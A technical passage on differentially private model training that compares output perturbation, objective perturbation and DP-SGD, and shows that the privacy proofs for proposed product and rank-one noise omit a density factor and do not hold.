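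The earlier quadratic example, with data curvature of 0.0025 in each of 100 directions and a best parameter vector of length 10, gives a better idea of the accuracy. The table gives the added training loss with Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, where setting all parameters to zero would add 0.125. The single-round methods use their best Λ, and the phased method uses the penalties from the theorem:

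| Method | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation, one round | 0.062 | 0.0013 |
| Output perturbation, in phases | 0.086 | 0.0008 |
| Objective perturbation | 0.035 | below 0.00002 |

The phased method outperforms the single round only on the larger dataset, and even this result is optimistic. The calculation scales the noise to the exact minimiser's sensitivity, whereas the published algorithm adds about four times as much noise. It also leaves out sampling error, which hurts the phased method more because no phase uses more than half of the records. Objective perturbation remains far ahead on the larger dataset because it benefits from the data's curvature in every direction. The phased method achieves the best possible guarantee for difficult datasets, but that guarantee does not make it the best choice for data with plenty of curvature.

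### When parameters are as numerous as records

The error rates above are of little use for comparing the methods when d is a sizeable fraction of n. Even non-private training then has an error that does not shrink as the dataset grows, so which method is better depends on the constants that the rates omit. Dwork and colleagues calculated these constants for linear regression with a Huber loss and for logistic regression, letting n and d grow together with a fixed ratio κ = d/n.

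In their set-up, each feature is a random number of size about 1/√d, so a feature vector has length about 1. Each true parameter is of order 1. The error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true parameters, so publishing all zeros gives an error of 1 if the true parameters have an average square of 1. The total penalty nΛ stays fixed as n grows. The accuracy prediction assumes random features, but the privacy guarantee holds for every dataset.

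The prediction comes from a small system of equations, two for linear regression and three for logistic regression. For squared loss and a vanishing penalty, it reduces to a simple formula. If the labels have noise variance s² and each coordinate of the vector b in objective perturbation has variance ν², the error for κ < 1 is

κs²/(1 − κ) + κ²ν²/(1 − κ)³.

The first term is the error without privacy. The second grows much faster than the first as κ approaches 1, because the data then have almost no curvature in some directions and minimisation divides the noise by that curvature. The second term is 0.014ν² at κ = 0.1 and 2ν² at κ = 0.5. Above κ = 1, some directions have no data curvature, and the error becomes infinite as the penalty vanishes.

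The training error behaves differently. Without privacy, it is zero once there are more parameters than records. With objective perturbation, it peaks at d = n. The noise adds 0.5ν² at κ = 0.5, 8.1ν² at κ = 0.9, 11ν² at κ = 1.1 and only 2ν² at κ = 2, so past the peak, adding features reduces the training error. The plots of this use ν = 0.2 and allow gradients of length up to 10. A single record can then shift the gradient by 50 standard deviations of the noise, so the plots show how the error behaves but correspond to almost no privacy.

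For output perturbation, the predicted error is the non-private error at the same penalty plus the variance of the output noise. That variance is proportional to 1/(nΛ)², so the method needs a strong penalty.

Solving Dwork and colleagues' equations shows which values of κ favour which method under meaningful privacy. The table uses ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵, a Huber loss with slope at most 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, and each method has its best penalty:

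| d/n | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.970 |

With 100 records per parameter, objective perturbation has about an eighth of the error of output perturbation. With two records per parameter, output perturbation has very slightly less error, but both models are barely better than publishing zeros. The gap of 0.004 is also smaller than the uncertainty in the privacy analysis, because the privacy bound is exact for output perturbation but not for objective perturbation. The reversal follows from the equations, but it has little practical value at this privacy level.

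The theory is less complete for noisy gradient descent. The number of steps must stay fixed as n grows, and the number of equations increases with the square of the number of steps. The results also require modified losses that average over the randomness in the labels, and these losses cannot be computed from real data without knowing the true model. The results agree with simulations, but they do not show how DP-SGD ranks against the other two methods on ordinary logistic regression.

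### What decides the ranking

The choice between output and objective perturbation depends most on how much curvature the data supply per parameter. The choice between objective perturbation and DP-SGD depends largely on whether a good learning rate can be found without using the private records, for example from past experience with similar data or from a public dataset drawn from the same population. With such a rate, DP-SGD did slightly better in Redberg and colleagues' tests. Otherwise, objective perturbation is the safer choice for strict privacy.

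The number of classes also affects the comparison. Engineers often train a linear classifier on features from a large pretrained network, sometimes with a hundred classes or more. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, depends on one inner product per class, so the sharper privacy proofs for objective perturbation do not apply. Training a separate yes-or-no model for each class satisfies their conditions, but every record then affects every model. With Gaussian noise and 100 classes, each model needs about ten times as much noise as a single model. DP-SGD avoids this increase because it clips the gradient for all classes together, and with feature vectors of length 1 that gradient is never longer than √2. Output perturbation avoids it for the same reason.

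A very small δ favours objective perturbation. Redberg and colleagues compared the Rényi guarantees of objective perturbation and DP-SGD, using n² DP-SGD steps that each include a given record with probability 1/n. At low orders α, DP-SGD has the stronger guarantee because its random batches protect each record well. Above a certain order this protection disappears, and the bound jumps towards n² times its earlier level. These high orders determine the guarantee when δ is very small. Objective perturbation has no such jump, and its guarantee at high orders approaches that of a single release with Gaussian noise.

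## Noise distributions proposed to replace the Gaussian

Several recent papers propose noise intended to be much shorter than Gaussian noise for the same privacy guarantee. The most extreme proposal is the product noise of *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, but a short calculation shows that its guarantee does not hold. In the running example (n = 10,000, d = 100, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵), the paper's formula gives output perturbation a noise vector with a mean length of about 0.18, compared with 1.4 for the shortest valid Gaussian noise and 4 for gamma noise. If the guarantee held, there would be little reason to use Gaussian noise for a model with more than about a dozen parameters.

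### One normal number times a random direction

Product noise has the form

b = σRu,

where R is the absolute value of a standard normal number and u is a uniformly random direction, independent of R. It is a spherical noise, like gamma and Gaussian noise, and differs from them only in the distribution of its length. A Gaussian vector has a length of about σ√d, whereas the length of product noise comes from one normal number, so its mean is about 0.8σ in any dimension. In exchange, σ has to grow with d.

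Ji and Li (2024), in *Less is More*, had already proposed the same noise as the "Rank-1 Singular Multivariate Gaussian" mechanism. (Ji is an author of both papers.) They draw a uniformly random direction and move a normally distributed distance along it. A negative distance only reverses the direction, and the reversed direction is also uniform, so the noise has the same distribution as σRu. The mechanism is called "Rank-1" because the covariance matrix of the noise has rank one once the direction is fixed.

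Ji and Li start from the fact that the privacy loss of Gaussian noise depends only on its component along v, the difference between the two possible minimisers. They concluded that the noise in the other d − 1 directions is unnecessary and that noise along a single random line would be enough.

But v can point in any direction, and in high dimension a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it. On average, only 1/d of the squared length of spherical noise lies along v, so in 100 dimensions a noise vector of length 10 typically has a component of about 1 along v. Spherical noise therefore needs to be about √d times as long as the component required along v.

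Ji and Li consider an attacker who projects the output onto a vector perpendicular to the noise, which would remove the noise completely. They dismiss this attack because the direction of the noise is secret, so an attacker has no chance of guessing an exactly perpendicular vector. But a nearly perpendicular vector is enough, and in high dimension almost any vector chosen in advance, including v itself, is nearly perpendicular to the noise.

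They also argue informally that the noise need not grow with the dimension, because the answers become more redundant as someone asks more queries about one dataset. That may be true of particular queries, but a proof based only on the sensitivity has to allow for changes in every direction.

The two papers differ in how they set the scale. With S for the sensitivity, Ji and Li use

σ = S√(2/(εψ)), where ψ = (δ·Γ((d − 1)/2) / (√π·Γ(d/2)))^(2/(d−2))

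and Γ is the gamma function. Since ψ approaches 1 as d grows, the noise would get slightly shorter in higher dimensions. They claim the guarantee only for ε below 1/d. The later paper claims its guarantee for every positive ε and uses

σ = St/ε, where t² = 2k^(4/d) · (d/4 + 3/2)^(1+4/d) / e^(1+2/d).

Here k is a constant that the user raises until a separate formula gives a small enough δ. In high dimension, k has little effect and t² is close to d/(2e), or about 0.18d.

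The table compares the scales at d = 100, ε = 0.005 and a claimed δ of 10⁻⁵, which is within Ji and Li's range. Lengths are in multiples of the sensitivity:

| Noise | σ | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one noise | 23 | 18 |
| Product noise | 1,125 | 898 |
| Gaussian, smallest σ | 446 | 4,450 |

For the same distribution and guarantee, the later formula gives a σ 49 times as large as the earlier one. Both formulas could still be correct, since a larger σ never weakens the guarantee, but the later proof does not show that the earlier, smaller σ is enough.

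The product-noise paper reports that, at δ = 10⁻⁵, product noise has a smaller expected squared length than noise from the classic Gaussian formula whenever d is at least 14. As d grows, the ratio of product noise's expected squared length to the Gaussian's approaches 1/(4e·ln(1.25/δ)), or about 1/127. The paper also reports that on RCV1, a collection of news stories, output perturbation with product noise reached a test accuracy of 95.64% at ε = 0.1, compared with 93.79% for the model without privacy.

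The claimed saving over Gaussian noise grows without limit as δ shrinks. This conflicts with the √(d log(1/δ)) lower bound for private averages, so the proof must contain a mistake.

### The factor missing from the density ratio

The privacy loss compares the densities of the output at a point in d-dimensional space. The product-noise proof splits each density into one for the length of the noise and one for its direction. It cancels the direction densities, because both are uniform, and compares only the length densities.

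This leaves out the conversion from lengths to points in space. Noise of length r spreads over a whole sphere, whose area is proportional to r^(d−1). If f(r) is the density of the length, the density at a point at distance r is therefore proportional to

f(r) / r^(d−1).

The factor r^(d−1) does not cancel between the two datasets, because the two noise vectors that give the same output usually have different lengths. For Gaussian and gamma noise, f(r) contains r^(d−1), so the factor disappears from the density in space. For product noise, f(r) is proportional to e^(−r²/(2σ²)), so the factor remains and makes the density infinite at the centre.

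Suppose that the data was D and the noise was b. Under D′, the same output requires the noise b + v. The true privacy loss is

(‖b + v‖² − ‖b‖²)/(2σ²) + (d − 1)·ln(‖b + v‖/‖b‖),

and the paper's ratio contains only the first term.

The missing term is usually much larger than the first. At d = 100, ε = 1 and a claimed δ of 10⁻⁵, the paper's formula gives σ ≈ 5.7S, and the median length of the noise is then about 3.9S. If a noise vector of this length is perpendicular to a v of length S, the first term is 0.015 and the missing term is 3.2. A typical draw therefore has a privacy loss of more than 3, although according to the proof the loss exceeds the limit of 1 with probability at most 10⁻⁵.

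The rest of the proof works only on the first term. It treats b, v and b + v as the sides of a random triangle and bounds their lengths by the diameter of the circle through its corners. It then bounds the probability of a large value by averaging a high power of the resulting expression. None of this is needed, since the triangle inequality alone limits the first term to RS/σ + S²/(2σ²), which does not contain d. With the paper's density ratio, σ would not have to grow with the dimension. The growth in the paper's formula comes from slack in the circle argument, not from the factor r^(d−1).

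### A check that needs no densities

Anyone can test the guarantee at d = 100, ε = 1 and σ = 5.7S by looking at one set of outputs, the ball of radius S/2 around the true minimiser θ₁:

1. If the data is D, the output lands in this ball when ‖b‖ is at most S/2, which means that R is at most 0.5/5.7 ≈ 0.088. A standard normal number is that close to zero with probability 0.07.
2. If the data is D′, and its minimiser θ₂ is at distance S from θ₁, the noise has to carry the output from θ₂ into the ball. Its direction must then be within 30° of the line from θ₂ to θ₁. The cosine c of the angle between a random direction and a fixed line has density proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). Integrating this from cos 30° to 1 gives a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.
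3. The definition of approximate differential privacy requires 0.07 ≤ e·2⁻¹⁰⁰ + δ.

So δ is at least about 0.07, which is 7,000 times the claimed value. About one output in 14 is so close to the true minimiser that the neighbouring dataset would almost never produce it.

The probability of such outputs falls only in inverse proportion to σ. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ would require a σ of about 40,000S, which gives a mean length of 32,000S, compared with 37S for Gaussian noise with the same guarantee. If σ stayed at 5.7S, ε would have to rise to about 945 to bring δ down to 10⁻⁵, because of the missing term.

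Both papers treat the high skewness and kurtosis of the noise's squared length as an advantage because most draws are then short relative to the average, but the shortest draws reveal the minimiser.

In *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms*, Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou (2026) found another mistake in Ji and Li's proof. The proof treats the noise vectors for the two datasets, b and b + v, as having independent directions, which would make them nearly perpendicular in high dimension. But for a given output, b and v determine b + v. It is b and v that are nearly perpendicular, and when b is long, b and b + v point in almost the same direction. The proof also leaves out the factor r^(d−1), because it compares densities along two separate lines.

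Wei and colleagues computed the true δ of the rank-one noise at d = 128 for a claimed δ of 10⁻⁵, and found 0.81 at ε = 0.1 and 0.9998 at ε = 8. A δ that close to 1 offers almost no protection. But Wei and colleagues used only values of ε above 1/128, where Ji and Li do not claim a guarantee. The ball argument covers the range where they do. It shows that at ε = 0.005, with the scales in the table above, δ is at least 0.017 for the rank-one noise and 0.00035 for the product noise.

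### Why other noise cannot beat the Gaussian in high dimension

The main result of Wei and colleagues is a theorem that no noise can improve on the Gaussian as the dimension grows to infinity. It applies under these conditions:

- The algorithm publishes a vector plus noise, and the distribution of the noise does not depend on the data.
- One record can move the vector by a distance of up to S in any direction.
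- ε and S stay fixed as d grows.
- δ is below a threshold that depends on ε. Their numerical checks put the threshold at 0.71 or more for ε = 0.5, 0.65 for ε = 1 and 0.20 for ε = 16, so every δ in sensible use qualifies.

In the limit of high dimension, no other noise, spherical or not, with the same expected squared length as Gaussian noise can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP with a smaller δ than the Gaussian achieves at the same ε.

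The proof begins by reducing the problem to spherical noise. Randomly rotating any noise makes it spherical and leaves its expected squared length unchanged. The rotation also cannot increase the worst-case δ, because the result is a mixture of rotated copies of the original noise, each with the same worst-case δ.

The next step fixes the length r of a spherical noise vector. In high dimension, its component along v is then almost normal, with standard deviation r/√d. For the purpose of telling D from D′, noise of length r therefore hides no more than Gaussian noise with variance r²/d in each coordinate. Wei and colleagues prove this by constructing a set of outputs for the attacker to test. The set contains the outputs whose component along v falls below a threshold, with a small correction for the output's length. Let g(V) be the smallest δ that Gaussian noise with variance V achieves,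 as given by Balle and Wang's exact formula. The noise then has a δ of at least

the average of g(r²/d) over the random length r,

apart from an error that vanishes as d grows.

Varying the length cannot help, because short draws lose more privacy than long draws gain. For small δ, the curve of g lies on or above its tangent line at V₀, the variance of the Gaussian noise. As in Jensen's inequality, the average of g(r²/d) is therefore at least g evaluated at the average of r²/d. Since the average of r²/d is V₀, the average of g(r²/d) is at least g(V₀) = δ.

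Gaussian noise loses almost nothing at this step because its length varies very little in high dimension. If the length were constant, the output would lie on a sphere around the true minimiser, and an attacker could rule out D′ by measuring one distance. The length of Gaussian noise varies just enough to prevent this.

The same average gives a better estimate of δ for product noise than the ball argument. At d = 100, ε = 1 and σ = 5.7S, the estimate is about 0.64, compared with a δ of 0.42 for Gaussian noise with the same expected squared length. This amount of noise is far too small for privacy whatever its shape, and the product distribution gives even less privacy than the Gaussian.

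The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show how close Gaussian noise is to optimal at d = 100. It applies only when error is measured by expected squared length, and it does not cover noise that adapts to the data.

Objective perturbation adds its noise to the objective rather than to the published vector, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But its general privacy guarantee must also hold for linear losses, for which the method just adds noise to a vector. In the running example, the best Gaussian analysis already comes within about 5% of that case. A different noise distribution could therefore improve the general guarantee only slightly, except through effects that vanish in high dimension.

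### Gamma noise under approximate privacy

In 2021, Dong, Su and Zhang proved a related central limit theorem for private queries, showing that all noise distributions in a restricted class behave like Gaussian noise as the dimension grows. They measured privacy by Gaussian differential privacy, which compares an attacker's task with telling apart two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. Within their class, Gaussian noise was the best choice in every dimension. Wei and colleagues' theorem covers all additive noise and uses the usual (ε, δ) definition, but holds only in the limit.

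The privacy loss of Gamma noise is β(‖b + v‖ − ‖b‖). When b is much longer than v, this is roughly β times the component of v along b. In high dimension, that component is almost normal with standard deviation ‖v‖/√d, so the loss has nearly the same distribution as under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √d/β in each coordinate.

In the running example, pure differential privacy requires β = 25, which gives gamma noise a mean length of 4. Accepting δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow β to rise to about 71, and the mean length would fall to about 1.4, the same as for the best Gaussian noise. At d = 100, nearly all of the difference in length between gamma and Gaussian noise therefore comes from the stricter privacy guarantee rather than the shape of the noise.

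In 2025, Joseph, Kulesza and Yu studied gamma noise under approximate privacy, calling it the ℓ₂ mechanism. According to Wei and colleagues, it outperformed Gaussian noise in some low-dimensional settings and did about as well in higher dimensions, which agrees with this calculation.

### What the accuracy experiments compared

The product-noise paper tested output perturbation on six datasets, with ε between 0.0001 and 0.1 and δ set to 1/n². Product noise was more accurate than Gaussian noise throughout. On RCV1, product noise reached 74.46% accuracy at ε ≈ 0.003. At the less strict ε ≈ 0.03, Gaussian noise reached 65.43% accuracy with the classic formula and 70.80% with the exact one. There is no reason to doubt that shorter noise improved accuracy, but the models did not have equal privacy.

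RCV1 has about 47,000 features, enough for the high-dimensional estimate to be accurate. At ε = 0.1, averaging g over the random length gives product noise a δ of about 0.21, which is too large for a published model. Gaussian noise that satisfies the definition with the same ε and δ has an expected squared length about a seventh that of product noise.

The private model beat the non-private one on RCV1, and the paper suggests that this is because the noise acts as regularisation and reduces overfitting. This could be true of noise in the objective, but output perturbation adds its noise after training. That noise is equally likely to raise or lower each record's score. Among records with the same score size and feature length, it is as likely to flip a correct prediction as a wrong one. Expected accuracy can therefore rise only if, for some such group, the original model was wrong more often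 than right. That can happen when a model is badly fitted or puts the boundary between the classes in the wrong place, as probably happened with the heavily penalised models on Adult in the 2011 experiments. The gain of almost two percentage points on RCV1 suggests that the non-private baseline was weak.

For objective perturbation, the paper used product noise in Approximate Minima Perturbation, the variant for inexact solvers. On Real-sim, another text dataset, this gave 94.45% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 93.51% for the better Gaussian version and 93.52% without privacy. The privacy proof uses the same incomplete density ratio, so it fails even for a linear loss.

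The distance between the private and non-private parameters also varies erratically with ε. With product noise on the MNIST digits, it was 0.2 at ε = 0.01, 6.0 at ε = 0.1, 1.3 at ε = 1 and 4.5 at ε = 10. A larger ε means weaker privacy and should normally bring the private model closer to the non-private one. The noise itself may partly explain the pattern, because the length of each noise vector depends on a single normally distributed number and so varies greatly between runs.

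The paper's last set of experiments replaced the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD with product noise. For a neural network trained on MNIST for 50 epochs, the paper reports ε = 0.99 with product noise, compared with 1.62 to 1.80 with Gaussian noise at similar accuracy. The paper calculates the total of 0.99 from the privacy guarantee for a single step, so the total is wrong if that guarantee is wrong.

The paper also reports membership inference attacks against the trained networks. The attacks scored 0.50 or 0.51 for both kinds of noise, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. These results don't show that the privacy guarantee holds, because the attackers saw only the model's predictions, whereas differential privacy has to hold against someone who sees the parameters and knows all the other records.

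### Improvements in low dimension

With only a few parameters, the component of a random direction along v is far from normal, and the shape of the noise makes more of a difference. Wei and colleagues searched a family of spherical distributions in which the length r has density proportional to

r^α · exp(−βr^p).

With α = d − 1, the family gives Gaussian noise for p = 2 and gamma noise for p = 1. Product noise has α = 0 and p = 2, so the family's formulas also apply to it.

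The exact δ for this family takes little computation, as long as α is at most d − 1. For a fixed length r, the privacy loss depends only on the angle between b and v, and it rises steadily as b turns towards v. The outputs with a loss above ε therefore correspond to a range of angles whose probability is known exactly. Averaging over r leaves a one-dimensional integral instead of one over d dimensions. Wei and colleagues also bound the numerical error of this integral, so rounding cannot invalidate the guarantee.

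They then searched for the α, β and p with the smallest expected squared length. At ε = 0.1, the best noise had an expected squared length up to 15% below that of both Gaussian and gamma noise, which makes the noise vector about 8% shorter. This is a best case because they chose the δ that gave the greatest advantage for each dimension. The advantage shrank rapidly as the dimension grew. They present the result as evidence that better noise exists in some settings and do not recommend replacing the Gaussian in general.

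Wei and colleagues also computed the combined privacy loss of repeated releases. The losses of independent releases add up, so the distribution of the total follows from repeated convolution, which is fast with Fourier transforms. In their test with gamma noise in ten dimensions and up to 32 releases, this required much less noise than dividing ε and δ equally among the releases. The method makes gamma noise more practical for algorithms with many noisy steps.

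Vinterbo had hoped for much larger gains from matching the noise to the dimension, but he withdrew these results because they depended on his extension to vectors, which contained an error. He had given each coordinate independent noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^p/p), measured the sensitivity in the p-norm, and chosen p separately for each number of columns. This seemed to give far smaller errors than Laplace or Gaussian noise, with an advantage that grew with the dimension. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues tested a similar family and found no exponent that improved on the Gaussian.

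The largest valid improvements are for cases when noise is added to a single number. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) uses noise from a mixture of normal distributions with equal variances, centred at 0, ±S, ±2S and so on. Each step away from zero divides the weight by e^ε. If replacing a record moves the true value by S, the peaks of the two output distributions line up, except at the ends, and the heights of matching peaks differ by a factor of e^ε. Privacy permits exactly this ratio, so each peak can be narrower than a single normal distribution would have to be.

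Liu and colleagues report that the mixture roughly halves the expected error of Gaussian noise and closes up to 99% of the gap between Gaussian noise and the best possible noise. It is most useful for large ε, such as the total of 19.61 that the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 redistricting data. For ε below 1, a Laplace distribution with its tails cut off is better. The mixture could protect a published average or accuracy score, but Liu and colleagues have not extended it to vectors, so it cannot yet replace the noise in output or objective perturbation.
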